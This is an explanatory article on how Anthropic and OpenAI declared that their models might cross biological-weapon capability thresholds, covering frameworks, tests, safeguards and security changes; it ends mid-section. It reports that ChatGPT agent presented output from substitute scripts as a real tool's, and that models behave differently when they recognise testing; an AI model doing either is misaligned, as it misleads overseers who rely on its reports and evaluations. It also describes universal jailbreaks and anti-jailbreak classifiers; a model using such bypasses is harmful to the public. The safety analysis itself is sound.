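# AI developers' declarations that their own models may have crossed dangerous capability thresholds

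## What a capability threshold is and what a declaration says

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which an AI model could contribute to severe harm unless its developer adds safeguards. AI companies define these thresholds in advance, publish them, and test new models against them. In biology, for example, a model reaches the threshold once it could significantly help someone with an ordinary science degree make a weapon. Developers set out their thresholds, and the safeguards each one requires, in a document called a safety framework.

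A declaration is a developer's public statement that one of its own models has reached a capability threshold or a warning level below it, or that the developer cannot rule this out. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which make the Claude, GPT and Gemini models, have all made declarations since May 2025. Declarations are unusual because the company announces that its own product may be dangerous and then, in most cases, releases it with extra protections. What a declaration means depends on what the company promised beforehand and on how it tests its models.

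### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Nobody could say when a model would become dangerous, so the developer made an if-then promise, writing down what it would have to do if a given ability appeared. One of the people who developed the idea with METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one of the first aims was to create "forcing functions". A company that has said publicly that training a model with ability X is unsafe without protection Y has a reason to get Y ready in time.

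OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), describing the risk categories as "tripwires" and admitting that the risk levels were speculative. Google DeepMind published its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies made a voluntary pledge to publish thresholds, which only three had done before. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), they agreed to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable", and to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the pledge in the UK government's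 *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but said that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". California and the European Union have since written rules on the same subject. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks by December 2025. Ten of them were among the original sixteen signatories. The other six signatories had still not published one, most of a year after the deadline.

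### From threat model to decision

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) compares the three early frameworks and finds the same dangers in each: biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that replicates itself or automates AI research. All three developers also promise that as a model approaches a threshold, they will strengthen the protections on its use and on its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy).

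The process starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and which obstacle the AI would remove. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In biology, OpenAI's concern is a novice who has basic technical training but lacks expert know-how. The threshold expresses that concern as a statement about what the model can do.

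OpenAI then divides the making of a biological weapon into five stages, from the idea to the release, and tests whether the model can supply critical information at each. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. They start with automated tests, each with a pass mark that OpenAI has set beforehand. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert probing or a laboratory study. The group weighs all the evidence, including how good the tests were, so the pass mark alone does not determine its finding. The finding is a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". A finding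 that the model has crossed the threshold brings the safeguards into force.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), by contrast, requires staff to make the case that a model is unlikely to reach the threshold. If they cannot, the company acts as though the model had passed it. Staff make this case after full testing, which a model gets if it is notably more capable than the last one fully tested. Anthropic takes this to mean a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or six months' worth of improvements in technique.

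Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and leaves more to a response plan the company writes for each case. The table shows the three as of mid-2025. CBRN refers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Threshold for biological weapons | What reaching it required | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
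| Anthropic | CBRN-3: the model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, CBRN weapons | AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights by non-state attackers; a further assessment to confirm that the model does not need the next level | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
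| OpenAI | High: the model gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Security controls at the High standard; misuse safeguards at the High standard before external release | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group; a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
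| Google DeepMind | CBRN uplift 1: the model significantly assists a low-resourced actor, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause a mass casualty event | A recommended security level (level 2 on a scale by the research institute RAND); a safety case, meaning a reasoned argument that the safeguards suffice, before general release | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council |

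A model could cross one of the three thresholds without crossing another, even though they look alike. OpenAI compares the model with the tools of 2021, so a new model can count as High even if it adds nothing to what last year's models offered. Google DeepMind's threshold concerns mass casualties, which is a higher bar than a single working weapon. OpenAI also has a second level, Critical, for a model that could help an expert create a highly dangerous new agent or complete all the engineering work on a biological threat without human intervention. The company promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

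In all three cases the company writes the threshold, designs the tests and judges the results. Outside experts may advise or run their own tests, but nobody outside the company's governance has to agree with its judgment. The company can also change the threshold. Google DeepMind's first framework had a threshold for "bio amateur enablement", which the company replaced within nine months with a differently worded one called CBRN uplift 1.

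### Four strengths of declaration

Declarations range from a mild warning to a flat statement of fact, and the exact wording fixes how much the developer has claimed.

In the mildest wording, a developer declares that a model has reached an alert threshold. Google DeepMind sets this threshold for its "early warning evaluations" low enough to flag a model that might reach the Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. In 2024 the company aimed to run a new round with every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. After an alert, it must work out how close the model is to the level and prepare a response plan, which may consist only of extra testing if the model is still far off.

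A developer goes further when it says it cannot rule out that its model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 required the stronger safeguards but "could not rule out the need" for them. Such a statement describes what the developer knows, and it can be true of a harmless model as well as a dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote to its 2025 policy that there may be a substantial period when it cannot exclude the risk to its satisfaction even though its models are not demonstrably close to the threshold.

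When a developer says it will treat a model as above the threshold, it is making a claim about its own conduct. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, this commitment follows automatically when the company cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. The admission of doubt and the commitment occur together so often that one term, "precautionary declaration", covers both. But a company could admit its doubt without adding safeguards, and the admission would then place very little burden on it.

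The strongest wording is a determination, in which the developer states that the model has met the threshold. It is the only wording that commits the developer to a claim about what the model can do, and the only one that later evidence could show to be wrong.

### Why tests end in "cannot rule out"

Most of the tests behind these statements can show only that a model is too weak to be dangerous. Safety researchers call this an inability argument. In *Safety Cases* (2024), a red team (people who play the attacker) lists the ways someone could cause a disaster with the model. The team then designs proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out any of those strategies. If the model still fails after its developers have trained it to succeed, they can conclude that the danger is absent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by researchers at the Centre for the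 Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, from risk model to proxy task to test result. Anthropic uses this kind of argument in its 2025 policy. To rule out that a model could replace one of its junior researchers, the company considers it enough to show that the model cannot do a wide range of programming tasks that take two to eight hours.

Developers have good reasons to test with proxy tasks. Nobody can responsibly run the direct experiment of having a novice build a weapon with a model's help. Proxy tasks are comparatively cheap, and a developer can repeat them for every model. For a long time the results were also clear, because the models failed. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models' limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) bases its sketch of a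 safety argument for a current model on the same claim of inability, but does not claim that such an argument would be sound even for near-term systems.

In an invented example, a developer writes 100 questions about why a batch of harmless brewer's yeast failed to grow. Each question describes the symptoms, and the right answer names the mistake. Trained technicians get 40 right. The developer reasons that a model that cannot match them could not coach a beginner through anything harder, and sets the pass mark at 40. This year's model scores 22, so the developer rules the danger out. Next year's model scores 71. That model can evidently diagnose a failed experiment from a written description, but the test doesn't show whether it could get a beginner through months of real work. The beginner would have to notice what went wrong, describe it properly, obtain the materials and have steady hands,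 and the test measured none of these.

Some rough numbers, also invented, illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the new model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would pass the yeast test 98% of the time. If harmless models now pass 70% of the time, because models in general know a lot of biology, a fail lowers the chance that the model is dangerous to under 1%, while a pass raises it only to about 13%. A few years earlier, when perhaps 5% of harmless models would have passed, a pass on the same test would have raised it to nearly 70%.

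Published scores have a similar weakness. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a frontier model that scored 43.8% on troubleshooting questions where experts scored 22.1%, and a 4.16-fold gain for novices who had AI help on computer-based tasks. The paper treats both figures as informative, but cautions that success on written or computer-based tasks may not predict success at laboratory work from start to finish. Test questions may also resemble material in the model's training data, which would inflate its score.

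Low scores have also become harder to trust, even though the method is supposed to deliver clear negative results. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024, in a statement still on its policy page (2026), that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

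A developer whose models keep improving ends up unable to say whether they have crossed a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which explains the company's February 2026 policy rewrite, calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly and easily, and evaluation methods cannot yet determine decisively what the models can do beyond those tests. The Seoul signatories had accepted in 2024 that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", which was too optimistic for biology.

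A good argument for the precautionary rule is that a developer that waited for proof of danger might get it only after someone had done the harm. Under the rule, the developer applies safeguards while the question is still open. But a declaration made on this basis persuades fewer people. Anthropic concedes that its internal uncertainty makes a weak case to others for joint action across the industry, and if a company can truthfully say "cannot rule out" of every strong new model, outsiders learn little about any one model from the phrase. Each declaration since Claude Opus 4 therefore has to be judged on whether it gave outsiders new information and whether anyone, including the developer, acted differently because of it.

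## Anthropic activates ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, then its most capable model, and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The company called this "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). On the same day it released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under its baseline ASL-2 safeguards. Both models had gone through the same main tests, so comparing the two decisions shows what the company meant by "cannot rule out".

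The threshold at issue was CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic STEM backgrounds in "obtaining, producing, or deploying CBRN weapons". An appendix to Anthropic's 2025 policy describes the test as how much further hypothetical attackers would get with full access to the model than with what was online in 2023. The attackers would have money and up to a year, but no specialist expertise at the start. Anthropic concedes that this comparison is hard to make in practice. It also keeps a list of specific capabilities that would worry it, but considers the list too sensitive to publish.

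The threshold covers four kinds of weapon, but the published evidence concerns only biological ones. In the two models' system card, which describes their tests and safeguards, Anthropic writes that it ran no chemical tests of its own and drew on analysis by the UK and US government AI institutes. It relied on the US National Nuclear Security Administration for nuclear and radiological risks and does not publish those results.

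### The planning trial

The test that came closest to the threshold was a trial with human participants. Anthropic hired people through two contracting firms and gave groups of eight to ten of them up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric that covered the key steps.

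The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic expresses such results as uplift, the model group's average divided by the control group's. Uplift was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Sonnet 4, compared with 1.53 for the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Anthropic's threat analysis had found that uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's result was within the acceptable range, but Anthropic concluded that it was too close to the 2.8 limit to rule out the danger. It judged Sonnet 4's result low enough to do so.

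That is a reasonable conclusion from groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 plans would have given an uplift of about 2.9. Anthropic reports a spread of 13 percentage points around both averages. If that is the standard deviation among roughly nine people per group, a 95% interval for Opus 4's true uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, with roughly a 30% chance that the true uplift exceeds 2.8. The same calculation for Sonnet 4 gives about 1.2 to 2.5, entirely below 2.8. These intervals are rough reconstructions, not Anthropic's own figures, and if the reported spread is a standard error instead, Sonnet 4's interval would also extend above 2.8.

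The control group averaged 25%, so even perfect plans from the Claude group would have produced an uplift of only 4, which is below the upper mark. Anthropic gave a "raw uplift" of 0.8 as an alternative mark. If that means the gap between the two groups' averages, perfect plans would have missed it too. The trial could therefore clear a model or fail to clear it, but it had almost no way of showing that a model was dangerous.

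The trial also measured plans on paper. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical failure, so a high score did not mean a workable plan. Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real-world attempts because they leave out hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It says it used a similar bound anyway to be conservative. The company uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and it admits to being unsure of the answer.

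Despite these limits, Anthropic's trial was the only one that the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed in its July 2025 comparison of seven companies. The other six were OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI.

### The other tests

Anthropic also ran automated tests, several of which it built with outside biosecurity groups. The results did not all point the same way.

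| Test | Anthropic's mark | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable at 2.8 or less; significant risk at 5 or more | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%; ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Long virology task 2 | Same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Bioweapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
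| Evading DNA-order screening | A complete, viable design that evades several screening methods, for at least one pathogen | None | None |
| Laboratory-biology questions (four sets) | Human level on all four | Three of four | Close on three |

The virology tasks required the model to work through a long process that included both design and laboratory protocols. On the first task, Opus 4 scored above the line Anthropic had set for ruling a model *in*. By the company's own standard, this was evidence that the model had reached the threshold, which is a stronger finding than a failure to rule it out. Anthropic says only that the result "increases our level of concern". This caution has some basis, because the score is the best of five attempts and a real novice might not know which attempt to trust.

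On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, which scored 18. Anthropic considers this test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand. It considers a separate test of virology troubleshooting no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the expert average.

Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience also spent three days questioning Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with no fixed pass mark. They reported that Opus 4 substantially increased risk in certain steps toward a weapon, and found smaller improvements in Sonnet 4. Both models kept making errors that would have stopped many real attackers. Anthropic wrote in its separate report on the safeguards that some outside testers found Opus 4 qualitatively different from any model they had tested before.

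This evidence strongly supports the claim that Anthropic could not rule out CBRN-3 for Opus 4. The decision to clear Sonnet 4 drew less notice and looks less well supported. Sonnet 4's virology scores of 55% and 63.5% both fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's scheme calls for additional evaluation. The planning trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic said was probably less capable than the released one. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the outcome.

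Anthropic's policy also required it to confirm that Opus 4 did not need the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, which concerns help to state weapons programmes. An outside expert tested the model for two days and found it about as capable as Sonnet 3.7. On four of six computational biology tasks, all the models scored clearly below the lower mark. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was still far from the ASL-4 threshold.

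### How Anthropic explained the decision

On the day of the release, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME magazine that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible" (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*). He had in mind a novice terrorist like Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. But "we're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," he said, only that it was close enough that Anthropic couldn't rule it out.

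Someone who read only the interview might think the tests had shown more than they did. Kaplan's argument rests mainly on the size of the possible harm. He told Perrigo that most other things a terrorist could do might kill ten or a hundred people, whereas COVID had killed millions. When the possible harm is that large, even a modest chance that the model had crossed the threshold could justify the safeguards.

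Anthropic has given two accounts of when it decided to activate the safeguards. In the system card, it says the test results led to the decision. In the safeguards report, it says it decided in early 2025, soon after releasing Sonnet 3.7, to protect its next most advanced model whether or not the tests showed a need. It wanted the protections ready before it had to use them, and it expected to need practice. Anthropic repeats this second account in the announcement and presents the step as allowed by its policy.

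The two accounts are compatible, but they affect how much the declaration reveals. A company that has already decided to add the safeguards loses little by admitting doubt about the model. On the other hand, the 2025 policy required the safeguards once Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so the voluntary part was preparing them early.

### What the safeguards covered and cost

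After consulting experts, Anthropic concluded that the danger of misuse lay in long, repeated help with a difficult process rather than in single facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, which are easy to find elsewhere. The safeguards against misuse therefore mainly target universal jailbreaks, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's defences across many questions.

The main defence is a set of classifiers, separate AI models that scan users' messages and Claude's output and block a narrow class of harmful content as it appears. Anthropic described which uses it would prohibit, which it would permit with some caution, and which were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples from those descriptions and trained the classifiers on them. At launch they covered only some biological weapons. Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic was leaving aside some weapons that could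 kill people but would probably not cause a pandemic.

Slower monitoring systems check conversations afterwards. They can use more computing power than a live filter, but they can't stop an answer before the user sees it. When Anthropic finds a jailbreak, it has a language model write many variations of the attack and trains a classifier on them. It aims to do this within days or weeks.

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outside researchers for finding jailbreaks. It first tested the new classifiers this way on Sonnet 3.7, with HackerOne, a company that organises such programmes, and then continued the bounty on Opus 4. Perrigo reports that one researcher found a universal jailbreak before Opus 4's release and received $25,000, and that Anthropic patched the vulnerability.

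The safeguards required some extra computing and wrongly blocked some users' conversations. Anthropic calls the extra computing "moderate" and says the company greatly reduced false alarms between the research version and the launch version. Biologists whose legitimate work is close to what the safeguards block can apply for exemptions through their organisations, which Anthropic vets. Claude was bringing in over $2 billion a year at the time, and Anthropic risked losing customers to competitors if the model refused too many requests.

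Anthropic added more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights from theft. An employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires. Company computers run only approved software. Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, which is a less common measure. The files are so large that a thief would need a long time to copy them out, and the unusual traffic might reveal the theft. Anthropic called these limits preliminary and said they were not yet low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

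In its policy, Anthropic expected a company at ASL-3 to have roughly 5 to 10% of its staff in security and related work, and it reported 5.2%. It aimed to stop criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies. It did not aim to stop governments that targeted it specifically, and it still considered itself vulnerable to those governments.

### The change to the security standard

On 14 May, eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the list of people its ASL-3 security had to stop. The previous version excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled staff working for a foreign government. The new version excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders.

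The word "sophisticated" is misleading here, because Anthropic applies it to any insider who has standing access to systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions therefore qualifies, and the standard no longer requires Anthropic to protect the weights from that person.

In its history of the policy, Anthropic calls the change "a minor revision". It argues that the dangers at this level do not warrant protection against either kind of insider. The CBRN-3 threat involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and Anthropic believes theft of the weights adds little to that threat.

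Critics objected within days that outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and that the change was not minor if it covered a large share of the technical staff. They also argued that criminal groups, which the standard still has to stop, often break in by taking over an employee's account, so it is hard to protect well against them while excluding the employees with the most useful access. They added that a stolen model might spread beyond the thief, and large numbers of people could then use an unguarded model, which is the situation Anthropic says it worries about.

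Anthropic's two-person approval rule partly addresses the point about stolen accounts, since one compromised account should not be enough to reach the weights. The objection about timing is harder to answer. The policy required ASL-3 security, or equivalent interim measures, as soon as the company could not make the case that Opus 4 was below the threshold. If Anthropic reached that point before 14 May with controls that met only the new wording, it briefly breached its own policy. It may instead have had temporary measures that met the old wording, but the public had no way to find out.

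I would not infer a breach from the timing alone. Anthropic published the change and its reasoning, which is defensible for the threat of a novice asking a chatbot for help. But changing a requirement just before having to meet it makes the requirement less convincing, whatever the motive.

On 31 March, Anthropic had also dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. It said thresholds do not fall naturally into such groups and that the commitment would add unnecessary complexity. As a result, when Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy defined the next threshold for weapons but left the details of the ASL-4 safeguards to a future update. Perrigo points out that the only penalty for breaking such a policy is damage to the company's reputation.

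### What became of the provisional step

Anthropic said in May 2025 that it would keep testing Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if it found that the model was below the threshold. More than a year later, it was still applying ASL-3 safeguards to new Opus models, and it does not appear to have published a finding on whether Opus 4 itself had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic then moved on to testing for the next threshold, ASL-4. The *Claude 4.1 System Card*, for an update to Opus 4, lists tests to rule out ASL-4, followed by some additional automated ASL-3 tests. A later Anthropic system card lists a virology trial with human participants at the ASL-4 level, and expert probing with CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre.

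Once the safeguards were running, Anthropic had little practical reason to settle whether Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them. A finding that it was dangerous would have changed nothing, and a finding that it was safe would have helped only if Anthropic wanted to remove protections that its next model would probably need anyway. Outsiders would have learned more from an answer than Anthropic would. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in 2026, it counted the faster development of the ASL-3 safeguards among its successes, according to AI News' *Anthropic Revises AI Safety Policy with Risk Reports*.

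In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), Anthropic disclosed a small 2024 pilot that looked at whether written help carries over to a laboratory. Eight people carried out basic biology protocols in a real laboratory, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude gave no visible advantage, but both groups did surprisingly well. Sceptics of AI biorisk often argue that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words. If novices can manage basic protocols with only the internet, tacit knowledge may protect less than many experts think.

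Anthropic acknowledges that neither finding is strong evidence, because the pilot had eight participants and the tasks were easy. The pilot also tested a model at least one generation older than Opus 4. By then, Anthropic was helping to fund a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, together with the non-profit Sentinel Bio. Independent researchers have since run a larger laboratory trial of novices, which is as relevant to OpenAI's biology declaration as to this one.

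In the September post, Anthropic also compares its 2025 trial with a 2023 experiment of similar design, which found no statistically significant difference between attack plans written with language models and plans written with only the internet. Anthropic takes its own trial as a sign that the models have improved since then. That is the most likely explanation, but the two experiments used different participants and graders, so the change cannot be attributed to the models alone. Anthropic describes the subject as one of low probability and high impact, and says its staff disagree about how large the risk is.

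In that post, the safeguards still applied only to the Opus 4 family, and Anthropic still called them precautionary. By the summer of 2026, the safeguards were routine. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) moves the safety levels to an appendix titled "Notes on ASLs", but the company's system cards still refer to ASL-3 protections.

### CB-1 and CB-2

The 2026 system cards distinguish two chemical and biological threats, the production of existing weapons (CB-1) and the production of novel ones (CB-2). In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic says it treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It judges the model's chemical and biological risk to be no higher than that of Claude Mythos 5, released in June, and applies the same ASL-3 protections it applied to Claude Opus 4.8.

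In 2025 Anthropic said that it could not rule out the CB-1 capability. In 2026 it says that it treats the model as having the capability, which is firmer wording but still not a determination. The change makes little difference to users because the safeguards are the same either way, but Anthropic no longer suggests that it might soon find them unnecessary.

Most of the uncertainty now concerns CB-2. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That is a much stronger statement about danger than anything the company said of Opus 4, which its testers thought unlikely to help experts much. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold.

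A model might save a skilled team a great deal of time on a known weapon without helping it invent a new one. The 2025 policy's second threshold, CBRN-4, covered substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme, and Anthropic's examples included both designing novel weapons and substantially speeding up existing processes. Under that wording, a model that greatly accelerated expert work on known weapons could have crossed CBRN-4, whereas CB-2, as the 2026 cards describe it, is about novelty.

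Anthropic had also revised the threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card. Its one-line explanation is that the revision makes the threshold "better track the threat model of concern". This does not show whether the new threshold is easier or harder to cross, and so whether Mythos 5 would have been below the old one.

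## OpenAI rates ChatGPT agent as High in biology, July 2025

On 18 June, four weeks after Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected its upcoming models to reach a similar threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls this level High and defines it as the point at which a model could help novices create biological or chemical threats. OpenAI still placed o3, its leading reasoning model, below High. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) that he expected some of o3's successors to reach it.

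Two months earlier, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* had already said that the company's models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices and would probably cross the threshold in the near future. OpenAI had also used the phrase "on the cusp" about an earlier product, deep research.

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks for a user. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that "we do not have definitive evidence that this model could meaningfully help a novice" to cause severe biological harm. The declaration was therefore precautionary, like Anthropic's in May. OpenAI mostly tested for biological risks, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe than chemical ones, and it used the results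 to rate both.

### The tests, and how o3 had done on them

OpenAI gave the agent the same four written biology tests it had given o3 in April. For most of the results below, it used "helpful-only" versions, which it had trained to answer even unsafe requests. The last row comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested the agent for OpenAI.

| Test | Human experts | o3, rated below High | ChatGPT agent, rated High |
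|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on the five stages of making a biological threat | No figure given | Above 20% at every stage | Above 20% at every stage |
| 350 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | 40% on average | Above 40% | Above 40%, no higher than earlier models |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | Median 42%, consensus 54% | 43% in April, lower when OpenAI re-scored it in July | Below 42%, but the highest of the models compared |
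| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80% |
| Ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature | No figure given | 1.5 right on average | 4 right |

ChatGPT agent and o3 got similar scores on the four tests that OpenAI ran itself. In April, o3 scored 43% on the protocol test, just above the median of 19 scientists with PhDs, and OpenAI rated the model below High. OpenAI then did more to remove answers that a model could look up, and o3's score fell. The agent, which OpenAI rated High, got the best score on the revised test but didn't reach the experts' median, which o3 had seemed to pass three months earlier. On the tacit knowledge test, OpenAI still listed o3 as its best model in August.

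SecureBio found a larger difference. Eight of its staff concluded that the agent performed at about o3's level on most tasks but did better when a task required finding and combining many sources. They said this gave it some new abilities particularly useful to a malicious user. The agent was also more accurate than o3 at identifying the ways to cause the most harm with the least effort. Two virologists who questioned it for about ten hours found that it could handle background reading, experimental design and protocols in a single request.

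This evidence comes from a small number of questions. SecureBio picked the ten literature questions because o3 usually got them wrong, which is a sensible way to look for new abilities but a poor way to measure the average difference between the models. With only o3's 15% chance on each question, the agent would still have got four or more right about 5% of the time. The agent also failed on 15 hard virology questions that o3 usually got wrong. Results from two other question sets aren't very useful because the product apparently changed during testing and began to answer after about 15 seconds instead of doing long research. In another task, the agent couldn't install a biological design tool, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the tool's.

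OpenAI also invited seven biosafety and biosecurity experts to use the helpful-only agent for three to five hours each. On average, they rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes, and that graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields would gain the most. They thought a beginner would still need laboratory skills and judgement, and that some of the agent's errors could set back even a semi-experienced person by months and cost thousands of dollars. The High threshold is about novices, so these limits are a reason to doubt that the agent had crossed it, although the experts did worry about a resourceful, persistent novice.

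### Whether the model or the judgement had changed

Stein-Perlman, an outside analyst who reviewed the system card, concluded that the agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. He had already questioned the o3 rating in *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), where he pointed out that o3 matched or beat the expert baselines on most of its biology tests. He argued that these results seemed to suggest dangerous capability and certainly didn't rule it out. OpenAI had not explained why it thought o3 was below the threshold, or what result would have changed its mind.

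If the two models were so alike, OpenAI's judgement may have changed more than its technology. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, is a better test of this than the agent. SecureBio ran the main GPT-5 reasoning model and o3 ten times each on the same question sets, and OpenAI published the scores. GPT-5 scored 41.4% on virology, compared with 42.0% for o3, and 53.7% on human pathogens, compared with 58.3%. The two were about level on molecular biology, and GPT-5 was slightly ahead only on the hardest general biology questions, with 47.6% compared with 44.1%. SecureBio's experts also found the two models broadly similar when they questioned them by hand. OpenAI still treated GPT-5 as High, and by that standard it should have treated o3 as High in April.

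OpenAI partly accepted this. In the agent's system card, it described the gain over earlier models as incremental and said that each recent step might look minor in isolation, but that together such steps could carry a model across the threshold. The argument is sound, because any threshold on a gradual scale will fall between two models that are nearly the same. But OpenAI had published no score at which High begins in biology, so outsiders could not check whether the last small step had crossed the threshold.

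Two OpenAI staff members gave fuller reasons when OpenAI released the agent. Keren Gu wrote that High is a "risk-based threshold", which applies if a model could significantly lower the barriers to misuse before any safety controls are applied, "even if risk isn't certain". On that reading, OpenAI did not need proof of the risk, and o3 might also have qualified. Boaz Barak wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". He thought models now supplied more than people could find through a search engine, though this might not have been true in 2024. He called the risk "very real", which is much stronger than the system card's wording.

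The inference mostly holds, though the agent was better at research across many sources. There may also be a practical reason for the timing. Under its framework, OpenAI can't release a High model until it has the matching safeguards. A High rating for o3 in April might have delayed that release. By July, the company had spent more than a year on biological safeguards and had already tried early versions of them on o3. Nothing in OpenAI's account shows that this influenced the April rating. But a company that rates its own models has a reason to avoid finding them dangerous until its safeguards are ready, and the sequence of events fits that explanation as well as the official one.

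### What the rating required

OpenAI based its safeguards on a study of how someone might turn a known respiratory virus into a weapon. With outside experts, the company identified the steps where failure would stop or badly delay an attacker and where AI could help most. It concluded that an attacker would have to question the model persistently for weeks or months. The safeguards therefore aim to prevent a long series of useful answers and to catch the user before the series is complete. OpenAI planned for novices, as the threshold requires, and for experts who wanted help with known threats.

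OpenAI described these protections:

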